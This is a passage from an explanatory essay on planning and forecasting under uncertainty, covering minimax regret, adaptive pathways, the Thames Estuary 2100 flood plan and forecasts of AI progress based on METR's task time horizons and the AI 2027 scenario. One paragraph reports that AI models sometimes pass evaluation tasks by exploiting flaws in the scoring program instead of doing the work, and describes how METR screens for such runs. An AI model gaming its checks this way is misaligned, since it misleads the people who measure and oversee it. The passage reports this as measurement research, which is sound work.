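The radiology mistake is easiest to see when every step between the trend and the decision is on paper.

| Step | What had happened by 2026 |
|---|---|
| Software gets better at reading scans | Yes |
| Radiologists use it | Partly; one 2024 estimate was 48% |
| Radiologists spend less time on each scan | Yes, in some trials |
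| The number of scans stays about the same | No, it rose |
| Hospitals need fewer radiologists | No |
| Someone who starts training now won't be needed | Unknown |

Hinton had good evidence for the first step, but his advice depended on the last. The fourth step failed, and a health economist could have questioned it in 2016 without knowing anything about neural networks.

It also helps to attach a probability to each step. Suppose each step in a chain either passes the direction on or reverses it, and that the steps are independent. If $p_i$ is the chance that step $i$ passes it on, the chance that the outcome moves the same way as the trend is

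$$P = \frac{1 + (2p_1 - 1)(2p_2 - 1)\cdots(2p_n - 1)}{2}.$$

If the link from a trend to the right action has five independent steps, and a planner has an 80% chance of getting the sign of each one right, the chance of getting the overall sign right is only 54%, even counting the cases where errors cancel out. If the sign of any single step is a 50% guess, the overall sign is too, however certain the others are. So a planner should look for the step with the least certain sign before working further on the trend itself.

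For a trend that may flatten, it helps to write down whether the decision depends on the total or on the yearly increase, and what the ceiling might be. A fall in the percentage growth rate can give some warning. In the example with a ceiling of 1,000, the rate falls from 97% in year 5 to 80% in year 8, while the number of new customers each year is still rising. Real data are noisier, so a planner may get less notice. For a trend that may reverse, it is better to ask forecasters for the probability of a fall than for their central estimate, because the economist who sees a 30% chance of recession will report 1.2% growth if asked only for a number.

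When models predict the direction of a trend, the planner can check whether they reproduce the past trend for the relevant season and place, and whether they do so for the right reasons. A failure doesn't prove that the projection is wrong, but it is a reason not to rely entirely on the predicted direction. Before acting on a widely known forecast, it is also worth asking what others will do and how long it will take to find out.

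## How do planners act when only the direction is agreed?

Putting a probability on each step between a trend and a decision works only if people can estimate those probabilities. Often they can't, or experts give different estimates. For example, a port's residents, engineers and ministers may all agree that the sea will rise but disagree by a metre or more about its level in 2100.

Lempert, Popper and Bankes call this deep uncertainty in their RAND report *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). The people involved in a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, how likely the possible outcomes are, or how to value them. Risk is easier to handle when the odds are known. The tanker town knew to start its pipeline because its engineers put the chance of failure within two years at 10%. If a second team had said 1%, and nobody could show which team was right, the cost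 formula would have given two starting dates, and the town would have had no way to choose between them.

Lempert and colleagues recommend that planners ask which actions today fit their long-term interests rather than what the long-term future will bring.

### Choosing without odds

Take a region whose need for water treatment will certainly grow. It can build a full-sized plant now, build a small one and extend it in stages, or wait. Nobody will put odds on when the need will arrive. The costs, in millions of euros, are:

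| Plan | Need arrives fast | Need arrives slowly | Need arrives much later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build in full now | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Build in stages | 120 | 85 | 40 |
| Wait | 250 | 90 | 10 |

Regret is how much worse a choice turned out than the best choice for the future that arrived. If the need arrives fast, the best choice is to build in full for 100, so a region that waited and paid 250 has a regret of 150. Subtracting the lowest cost in each column from the other costs gives the regrets:

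| Plan | Fast | Slowly | Much later | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build in full now | 0 | 15 | 90 | 90 |
| Build in stages | 20 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Wait | 150 | 5 | 0 | 150 |

The minimax regret rule, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, is to choose the plan whose largest regret is smallest. Here that is the staged plan, which is the cheapest in only one column but never costs more than 30 above the cheapest. The region can work this out without probabilities. A planner who wanted to minimise the highest possible cost would build in full instead, because that plan's highest cost is 100, while the others' are 120 and 250. That rule doesn't account for the 90 the region would waste if the need came much later.

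People who have views about the odds may also choose the staged plan. If we leave out the middle column for simplicity and let $p$ be the chance that the need arrives fast, the staged plan costs $40 + 80p$ on average, waiting costs $10 + 240p$ and building in full costs 100. The staged plan is cheapest when $p$ is between 19% and 75%. An engineer who says 25% and one who says 70% can therefore both support it, and the region can start building before they agree on the odds.

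The result depends on the numbers. Suppose that extending the small plant in a hurry means shutting it down, so the staged plan costs 200 instead of 120 if the need arrives fast. Its largest regret is then 100, and under the rule the region should build in full. If instead waiting cost only 125 in the fast case, its largest regret would be 25 and the region should wait.

### Looking for the futures in which a plan fails

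Most real plans depend on more than three futures. Robust Decision Making, which RAND researchers developed, uses computer simulations to test a plan against many possible futures. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, contrast it with the usual practice of using models and data to describe a single best-estimate future. The analyst proposes a plan, runs the simulations to find out where it fails, and revises it. An example of a town with 25 simulated futures is enough to show the steps.

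1. **Propose a plan.** The town uses 80 units of water a year, and its wells can supply 100. Demand may grow by anything from 0 to 2 units a year, and the wells may lose anything from 0 to 2 units a year. The middle forecast is 1 unit for each, so the 20 spare units would last ten years. The town's plan, based on that forecast, is to have a pipeline carrying 30 units ready in year 10.
2. **Test it.** The analyst tries five values for each rate (0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2) in every combination and runs each of the 25 futures for 20 years. In ten of them the town runs short of water.
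3. **Find where it fails.** In all ten futures, the two rates add up to more than 2 units a year. The plan works in every other future.
4. **Revise it and test again.** If the pipeline is ready in year 5, the town runs short in only six futures. The analyst then adds a rule for the years after the pipeline opens. When spare capacity falls to 12 units, the town starts a second pipeline of the same size, which takes three years to build. At the fastest possible rate, 4 units a year, those 12 units last exactly three years.

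| Plan | Futures with a shortage, out of 25 | Futures in which the town starts a second pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| One pipeline, ready in year 10 | 10 | 0 |
| One pipeline, ready in year 5 | 6 | 0 |
| One pipeline in year 5, another when 12 units are left | 0 | 15 |
| Two pipelines, both ready in year 5 | 0 | 25 |

The condition in step 3 is the useful result, because the town's experts no longer have to agree on a forecast of demand or of the wells. They only have to say whether they can rule out a combined loss of more than 2 units a year. If they can't, the original plan isn't safe enough. The ten failures out of 25 don't mean that the plan has a 40% chance of failing, because the analyst picked the futures to cover the range and doesn't know how likely each one is.

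A real analysis varies many more factors, so the model has to run quickly. According to Walker, Haasnoot and Kwakkel (2013), a key tool for this kind of planning is a fast, simple model that analysts can run many times.

### Tipping points and triggers

The rule about 12 spare units is a trigger, which is an observation chosen in advance that starts the next step of a plan. Planners of Dutch water defences began using such rules because forecasts kept changing. *Lessons from a decade of adaptive pathways studies for climate adaptation* (Haasnoot, Di Fant and colleagues, 2024) describes how a new generation of climate scenarios had forced the Dutch to change regulations and update existing plans. The planners wanted a method that depended less on any particular set of scenarios, so they began to ask under what conditions a defence would stop being good enough.

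Planners call the condition under which a defence stops being adequate its tipping point. A sea wall that can cope with another 50 cm of sea level rise has the same tipping point in every scenario, and only the date differs. If the sea rises by 3.6 mm a year, the wall lasts about 139 years, and if it rises by 10 mm a year, the wall lasts 50.

Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, combined this idea with an older method of contingency planning. In outline, the planner:

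1. states what the plan must achieve in a form that can be checked, such as a safety standard for floods;
2. lists the possible actions and finds the tipping point of each;
3. uses many scenarios to estimate when each tipping point might arrive;
4. draws a map of the routes from one action to the next;
5. chooses what to do now, including whatever keeps the later routes open;
6. decides what to monitor and which value will trigger the next action;
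7. starts over if the assumptions behind the plan no longer hold.

The dates in step 3 only need to be "roughly right", such as about 50 years, with 40 at the earliest and 60 at the latest, because the trigger will set the actual date.

The map in step 4 looks like a metro map, with actions as lines, tipping points as the ends of lines, and stations where planners can switch to another action. In the 2013 paper's example, the current policy starts to miss its targets after four years. Actions A and D would then meet them for the rest of the century in every scenario, and Action C would in every scenario except one. Action B would last only about five years before the planner had to switch again. It is therefore hard to justify unless those five years would bring information worth the expense, as they might for an investor with a good reason to wait.

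A trigger has to come before the tipping point, since the next action has a lead time. If conditions worsen at a rate $r$ and the next action takes $L$ years, then

$$\text{trigger} = \text{tipping point} - rL.$$

In the town with the pipelines, the tipping point is zero spare units and the allowance $rL$ is 4 × 3 = 12 units.

### The Thames plan

The best-known plan of this type is Thames Estuary 2100, which protects London from tidal flooding. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk from rivers and the sea in England, published it with partners in 2012. The defences include 330 km of walls and embankments and the Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates in east London that has operated since 1982. They protect 1.42 million people, according to *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), the agency's review of the plan's first decade.

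Everyone involved agrees that the sea will keep rising, and the review expects it to do so for centuries in every climate scenario. The pace is much less certain because it depends on future emissions and on how the Antarctic ice sheet behaves. The Environment Agency designed the original plan for 90 cm of sea-level rise by 2100 but made it adaptable to as much as 2.7 m.

The planners have fixed how high the walls must be in each phase, but the deadlines may move if projections change, according to the Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*. Some walls upstream of the barrier, for example, must be about 50 cm higher by 2050 and another 50 cm higher by 2090.

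The Agency has not yet chosen among seven options for the barrier itself, which include upgrading it, creating areas that store flood water and building a new barrier further downstream. Four of them have very similar costs and benefits. The Agency will choose by 2040. Until then it needs the right to land for all the options, so it has to hold on to sites in an estuary where land is in great demand. Barriers with locks and a second set of gates are too expensive to justify on current projections, but the Agency expects to need one by 2120 whichever option it picks.

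The Environment Agency tracks ten indicators, including sea level, river flows, the condition of the walls, the number of people at risk and how often the barrier closes. It reviews them every five years and updates the whole plan every ten, according to its *Taking an adaptive approach*. At Southend, near the mouth of the estuary, the sea rose by an average of 1.4 mm a year between 1911 and 2018, but by 3.6 mm a year from 1990. The Met Office's *Climate extremes are becoming the new ‘normal’ for the UK* (2026) reports a similar acceleration around the UK, where two thirds of the rise since 1901 came in the last three decades.

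The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists the main changes from the first full revision.

| Step | Deadline in the 2012 plan | Deadline in the 2023 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the walls downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Choose the barrier's future | 2050 | 2040 |
| Raise the walls upstream | 2065 | 2050 |
| Have the new or upgraded barrier working | 2070 | 2070 |
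| Raise the upstream walls again | 2100 | 2090 |

Higher upstream walls let the Agency leave the barrier's gates open on more high tides. This matters because engineers don't have enough time to maintain the gates if they close more than about 50 times a year on average. *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool*, by Brand and Haigh, describes a model that repeatedly simulates closures, allowing for storm surges and the natural cycles that make tides higher in some years. Its results, together with newer climate data, led the Agency to bring the deadline for raising the upstream walls forward by 15 years.

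The deadline for choosing the barrier's future moved for a different reason. London still needs the barrier by 2070, but the Agency wanted more time for planning and approval before construction, so it now allows 30 years between the choice and the opening instead of 20. The planners had underestimated the lead time, and more climate research would not have revealed that error.

### When a trigger fails

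A trigger is unreliable when the measure it depends on varies so much from year to year that the trend is hard to detect. By the time of the 2021 review, yearly closures of the Thames Barrier had shown no statistically significant increase, even though the sea had been rising for decades. The Agency closed the barrier five times or fewer in most years, but 24 times in 2000–01, 20 times in 2002–03 and 50 times in 2013–14. A rule to act after 20 closures in a year would have been triggered three times by 2014, though none of those years was part of a lasting increase. Similarly, 93% of the river flows that the Agency analysed had increased over 30 years, but it couldn't tell whether the increases were due to chance.

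Planners can smooth a noisy signal by averaging it, but the average lags behind the true level, which leaves them less time to act. If Thames Barrier closures are rising steadily, the average of the last ten years is about the true level five years ago. The Thames planners instead use projections of sea level, which changes more smoothly, to estimate when closures will reach the limit. This brings back some of the dependence on forecasts that triggers were supposed to remove.

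A trigger can also be clear but too late. Suppose a wall takes 30 years to replace and planners assume that the sea will keep rising by 3.6 mm a year. They will set the trigger 11 cm below the tipping point. If the rise then speeds up to 10 mm a year, roughly the average pace up to 2100 in the highest official projection for the estuary, they will have only 11 years to replace the wall.

The Thames Barrier may already be in this position. The Greenwich Wire (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that senior Environment Agency officials had told ministers the barrier may need replacing between 2050 and 2060. The officials said the gates were closing more often than expected and a new barrier could take up to 30 years to build.

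| If London needs the new barrier by | Latest start, if it takes 30 years |
|---|---|
| 2070 (the published plan) | 2040 |
| 2060 | 2030 |
| 2050 | 2020 |

If the earliest date is right, the deadline for starting passed six years ago. If planners wait until closures reach 50 a year, which the officials expect by 2035, the new barrier might not open until 2065.

These are officials' estimates in a newspaper, and the published date is still 2070. The two dates also rest on different tipping points. The Agency chose 2070 because it expects the sea to be too high by then for the barrier to give the required protection against storm tides. The officials are worried about wear, which could end the barrier's useful life while it is still tall enough.

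Raising the upstream walls on time would reduce the wear, but the Agency maintains only 12% of the estuary's fixed defences. Landowners and other organisations are responsible for the rest. According to Rosanes, in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner*, some people inside the Agency doubt it can get enough landowners to take part.

### Who picked the futures?

Critics of these methods point out that the analyst chooses the futures and the options, and that those choices can decide the result. Minimax regret is especially sensitive to them. For example, a fourth future could be added to the region's table, in which the need arrives extremely fast and building in full costs 100, building in stages 220 and waiting 400. The staged plan's largest regret would rise to 120, so the rule would now favour building in full. It would do so even if everyone thought the new future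 had a one-in-a-million chance, because the rule ignores probabilities.

The usual reply is to ask how likely the extra future would have to be to change the decision. If the region's three original futures were equally likely, the new one would need a chance of more than about 13% before building in full became cheaper on average. People who can't agree on the exact odds may well agree that they are below 13%. This seems to be the best way to use such tables, though it reintroduces probabilities.

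The statistician Herman Chernoff raised another objection in 1954. Under minimax regret, adding an option nobody chooses can change the choice between the others. Suppose a contractor offers the region a long-term deal that costs 20 if the need arrives fast and 200 otherwise.

| Plan | Largest regret without the contractor's offer | Largest regret with it |
|---|---|---|
| Build in full now | 90 | 90 |
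| Build in stages | 30 | 100 |
| Wait | 150 | 230 |
| Accept the contractor's offer | – | 190 |

The offer is the second-worst plan in the table, so the region turns it down. But the offer lowers the best possible cost in the fast case from 100 to 20, which adds 80 to every other plan's regret in that case. The rule now picks building in full instead of building in stages, although neither plan's costs have changed.

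Defenders can say that the offer is relevant because voters will know that the region could have paid 20 and will blame the planners for paying more. Voters may behave that way, but that is a poor reason to prefer one plant to another. A planner can reduce the problem by dropping far-fetched options before calculating regrets and by showing decision-makers the costs as well. If adding or removing one option changes the choice, the rule alone isn't enough to decide.

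### An excuse for delay?

A plan that leaves big decisions for later is easy to abuse. A minister can announce that the city is "monitoring the situation", call the plan adaptive and leave the costs to a successor. Haasnoot and Di Fant acknowledge in their review that efforts to adapt to climate change are often too small and too slow, and that long-term funding remains a problem.

The Thames plan has some protection against this, because its deadlines are public and every deadline that changed in the 2023 revision moved earlier. Its funding is less secure. The Environment Agency's *Funding Thames Estuary 2100* puts the cost of the whole plan from 2023 to 2100 at £16.2 billion, about 50% more than the 2012 estimate, partly because the defences are deteriorating faster than expected. Officials now estimate that replacing the barrier alone would cost at least £20 billion. Rosanes reports that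 nobody has yet decided who will pay, and a trigger to start building does little good if the government has set aside no money for the work.

### Do these plans beat a good forecast?

It is hard to measure whether adaptive plans do better than plans based on a forecast, because nobody can observe how London's estuary, for example, would have fared under another plan. The 2013 paper by Haasnoot and colleagues quotes an earlier warning that results from a single plan can't show that a planning method works unless a competing plan runs alongside it. Haasnoot and colleagues applied their own method to water management in the Rhine delta, but only on paper, and concluded that it was worth testing further.

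Later research has covered far more cases without settling whether adaptive planning improves decisions. A 2024 review by Haasnoot and colleagues analysed 238 papers on adaptive pathways and found that the method was moving from theory into practice. But the reviewers relied mostly on planning documents and their own experience to judge whether it had improved decisions, and some of them had helped invent it. *Comparing Robust Decision-Making and Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways for model-based decision support* (Kwakkel, Haasnoot and Walker, 2016) tests two adaptive methods against each other, so it can't show whether either is better than a forecast.

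Simulations can compare the two plans, but which one does better depends on how wrong the forecast might be. In the town with 25 simulated futures, the plan based on the middle forecast ran short of water in ten, while the adaptive plan with a trigger never did. In the other 15, the forecast-based plan also prevented shortages and let the town pay for its pipeline five years later than the adaptive plan did, so a town with a reliable forecast would have wasted money on the adaptive plan.

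The Thames provides a little evidence from practice. The 2012 dates for the upstream walls were 15 years later than the Agency now thinks necessary, and this was found in reviews decades in advance. But a planner who relied on forecasts could have updated them too. The adaptive plan has a clearer advantage for the new barrier, because the Agency has kept several sites available and is less likely to have nowhere to build if the forecast changes.

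## How well have the pace and dates of AI progress been forecast?

The Thames planners moved some of their deadlines by 10 or 15 years after a decade of measurements. The best-known AI forecasters moved their predicted dates by several years within 19 months, first later and then earlier again. Throughout that time, they correctly expected AI to become more capable.

The AI questions in the 2022 tournament showed that predicting that direction takes little skill. Predicting dates is much harder. Many forecasts are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost any mental work as well as people. The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that it would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 changed the date to 2040, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Other forecasts have moved earlier. Tom Davidson's model first gave 2040, but with newer data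 on computing and algorithms it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s. The median answer in a 2023 survey of AI academics was 2047 or 2116, depending on how the question defined the milestone.

### How METR measures progress

Most forecasts of the pace now start from a measurement by METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, which introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's task time horizon is the human working time of tasks that the model completes half the time. It describes how hard the tasks are and says nothing about how long the model works, since AI agents usually finish several times faster than people. The procedure, from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has four steps:

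1. Skilled professionals attempt each task, mostly in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times.
2. The model attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results.
3. METR fits a curve for the probability $p$ that the model completes a task that takes people $t$ minutes:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t.$$

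4. The task time horizon is the $t$ at which $p$ is one half. The left side is then zero, so $t = 2^{\alpha/\beta}$.

If $\alpha = 4$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the task time horizon is $2^8 = 256$ minutes, or just over four hours. For an 80% success rate, the left side is 1.39 and $t$ is about 37 minutes. A model with a four-hour task time horizon can therefore fail one time in five on jobs that take people 37 minutes.

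To find the doubling time, METR plots the logarithm of the task time horizon against each leading model's release date and fits a straight line:

$$\log_2 H = a + \frac{d}{D}.$$

Here $H$ is the task time horizon, $d$ the release date in days and $D$ the doubling time. If one model has a time horizon of one hour and another, released 393 days later, has a time horizon of eight hours, the horizon has doubled three times, or once every 131 days. Steady doubling fitted the data up to March 2025 far better than growth by a fixed amount each year. METR doesn't fit an S-shaped curve because it has seen no slowdown from which to estimate a ceiling.

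### From seven months to 3.6

The January 2026 figures in the table come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*. The November figure comes from The Information, as cited in Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

| Published | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to 2025 | about 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| January 2026 | since 2023 | 131 days (4.3 months) | 6.9-fold |
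| January 2026 | since 2024 | 89 days (2.9 months) | 17-fold |
| November 2026 | recent models | about 3.6 months | 10-fold |

Progress sped up, but that explains only part of the drop in doubling time from seven months to 4.3. METR's January estimate for the whole period since 2019 was still seven months. For models since 2023, the doubling time was already 165 days on the old set of tasks. The new set cut it to 131 days because it lowered the scores of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

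People who tried to predict changes in the pace have erred in both directions. Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had seen reasonably good arguments that models might reach a time horizon of eight hours by August 2025, as AI companies spent far more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. GPT-5, released that month, reached about two and a quarter hours. *METR Time Horizons*, a forecast from early 2026, put growth at about tenfold a year and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. In November 2026 growth was still about tenfold a year, though the slowdown may yet come in 2027.

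### The pace is sturdier than the level

METR treats the human time for each task as known, although the estimate often rests on a few attempts and leaves out the people who failed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, allowed for these errors. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the time horizons themselves changed much more. Counting the failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and an error as large as the typical difference in speed between two people shifted them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

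If every human time is too short by the same factor $c$, every task time horizon is also too short by $c$. The logarithm of the horizon is then too low by $\log_2 c$ at every date, so the straight trend line shifts down but keeps its slope.

An error that grows with task length would change the slope. If the people who timed the hardest tasks were twice as fast as those who timed the easy ones, a measured rise from 15 minutes to 16 hours would really be seven doublings instead of six, and the doubling time would be 3.7 months instead of 4.3. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this and has asked METR for the data.

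For someone who needs a date, an error in the level usually matters less than an error in the pace. The next table shows how long the trend would take to go from a task time horizon of one working week (40 hours) to each of three higher levels.

| Doubling time | A month's work (160 hours) | A year's work (2,000 hours) | Ten years' work (20,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 14 months | 40 months | 63 months |
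| 4.3 months | 9 months | 24 months | 39 months |
| 3.6 months | 7 months | 20 months | 32 months |

If the true starting level is 2.3 times lower, every date in the bottom row is only about four months later. The choice of column makes a much bigger difference, and nobody knows which one is right. The AI 2027 team, which used task time horizons to forecast when coding would be automated, wrote in August 2026 that it was unclear whether any finite time horizon would mark that point.

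The AI Futures Project argues that the trend line for AI task time horizons must eventually bend upwards, because an AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a reason why this might happen soon. A month-long project is usually easier to split into parts than a one-hour debugging job, so a model that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to manage much longer ones by dividing them up. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, since splitting a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

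### Too few long tasks

The tasks behind the original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so they were soon too short to measure the best models well. In January METR raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but it had timed people on only five of the 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. METR put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

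Cheating adds to the uncertainty, because a model can sometimes pass by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the work. METR searches for such runs with language models and keywords, and several people review the suspicious ones before it settles the scores. How it scores these runs matters a lot on long tasks. The example model with a four-hour task time horizon would complete about 39% of tasks that take people eight hours. If it cheated on another 15% of them and METR counted those runs as successes, the rate would be 54%, and the measured task time horizon would be more than eight hours.

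METR's curve also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced the straight-line relationship with a flexible curve, which predicted held-out runs better. Among tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty for AI hardly rises with length. Extending AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

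Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, and their finding may suggest that ability has been growing faster than the chart implies. Leading models crossed much of the easy stretch during 2024, when Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 185 days. In 2025, in the harder stretch above it, the doubling time fell to about 135 days. But the human times for 29% of the tasks are expert estimates, and the longest tasks, which are needed to measure future growth, have the least data.

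### Forecasting the end of 2026

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, came third among 421 people in a contest to forecast AI in 2025. In mid-January 2026, Cotra predicted a task time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. The best model's time horizon was then about five hours. At the pace since 2019, a little less than two doublings a year, it would have reached just under 20 hours, and Cotra went higher to allow for the chance that the pace had increased.

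Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours weeks later. On 5 March Cotra withdrew the forecast, calling it "much too conservative", and guessed that agents would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

In November the leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had time horizons of about one working week. That is well above the median of Cotra's January forecast, at roughly its 80th percentile, but far below the March guess, which would need another 1.3 doublings in the last six weeks of the year. Cotra's March revision was in the right direction but apparently too large.

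Simple trend extrapolation would have been more accurate than either forecast if the forecaster had picked the right trend. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a measured time horizon of 320 minutes. METR's January post gave doubling times for three periods, and extrapolating from 320 minutes with each one gives a different forecast for November 2026.

| Doubling time | Period it came from | Implied level in November 2026 |
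|---|---|---|
| 196 days | since 2019 | 19 hours |
| 131 days | since 2023 | 37 hours |
| 89 days | since 2024 | 92 hours |

The middle row is close to 40 hours, but nobody could have known in January which row to trust, and the figure of one working week is a round number from a new set of tasks. Using any of the three rows, a forecaster would have been right that models would handle longer tasks.

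### AI 2027 and its changing dates

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, published the scenario *AI 2027* with several colleagues. In it, AI automates coding and then AI research in 2027, and each generation of models builds a better one until they far surpass people. The scenario calls this an intelligence explosion. Kokotajlo and his colleagues were less sure of the year than the title suggests. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 during the writing, but they kept 2027 because he still thought it the most likely single year.

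| When | What the authors forecast | What moved them |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion most likely in 2027 | Starting point |
| December 2025 | Automated coding around 2032 in their main model | A new model of how much AI speeds up AI research |
| Early 2026 | Explosion from mid-2028 to mid-2030 if the 2025 pace held | Grading of their 2025 predictions |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier than before | New measures of progress, and a pace of 70% to 90% of the scenario's |
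| November 2026 | AI that makes human AI researchers unnecessary, probably in 2027 | METR's study of Anthropic |

The rows don't all date the same milestone, which makes the changes look a little tidier than they were.

The biggest move to a later date came when the AI Futures Project's new model put the automation of coding three to five years later than the old one had, mainly because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before it could fully automate coding. The group acknowledged that this change in modelling had shifted its forecast more than new evidence had. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported the new dates as a retreat. Kokotajlo wrote on X that things seemed to be going "somewhat slower" than the scenario.

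*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) found that progress on quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, a milestone predicted for January 2027, 21 months after AI 2027 was published, would take 32 months and arrive in December 2027. The AI Futures Project then added some months because it expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in future.

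The 65% figure depends heavily on the averaging method. Averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories gives 75%, but seven of those 15 predictions were about computing power. Coding task time horizons, measured at 80% success, progressed at 104% of the pace in one of the authors' central forecasts, but at 66% of the pace on their published graph, which contained an error. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, were 74.5% in mid-2025, well below the forecast of 85%.

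The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts in both directions, and it subtitled its first quarterly update of 2026 "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" The largest move back toward earlier dates came in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the increase. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of that at under 4%.

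Several methods then gave similar dates. Extending the recent pace in a straight line gave the end of 2027 at the latest, extrapolating staff reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028, and keeping only the runs of the old model that matched METR's estimate gave February 2027. The results don't independently confirm one another, because several build on the same estimate. In December 2025, co-author Eli Lifland had put the 10th percentile for automated coding in mid-2027 and the 90th in 2085. Eleven months later, he expected an even more advanced milestone in 2027. His earlier range had included 2027, but it spanned more than 50 years.

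Outsiders can't check the evidence behind this revision. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it, saying that it could help competitors. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) read the assessment as a sign that AI might take over its own improvement in less than a year, but acknowledged that the estimates could be wrong.

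### How 421 forecasters did on 2025

Epoch AI, a research group, worked with the AI Futures Project and the AI Digest to review 421 people's forecasts of AI progress over 2025. Most of the forecasters had worked in AI for five years or less, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Question | Start | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
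| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (human expert = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software bugs | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
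| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% |

Every measure in the table moved in the direction that the median forecaster expected. The forecast size of the change was about right on two of the five benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. Forecasters did worse on revenue, which they underestimated by almost half, and on public concern, which they expected to rise about nine times as much as it did.

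The starting figure for revenue was several months old, which explains some of that error. OpenAI and Anthropic together already had about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. But even from there, the growth of two to three times a year that many respondents assumed would have led to at most $19 billion, whereas revenue grew almost fivefold. The respondents were probably more optimistic about fast AI progress than almost anyone else, and they still underestimated it.

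### Work that no program can score

A benchmark forecast can be accurate and still mislead about what AI can do at work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all of which mostly cover programming and mathematics. In those fields, a program can check the answer and supply the rewards for reinforcement learning. Research often lacks such a check. For example, nobody can quickly verify that a new direction was a good choice.

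METR added tasks of this kind to its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are improving here too. Newer ones such as Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below" it, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's Matt Putz expects that trends on such work will remain hard to establish, which would leave forecasters without a measured trend to extrapolate.

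OpenAI reported the same week that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original ones. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used internal data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the gap in the length of tasks that models complete with 80% success. An extrapolation of METR's measurements put this length at 26.7 hours for the best model as of 1 September, which was 133 times OpenAI's figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Between June and October, OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly than the extrapolations.

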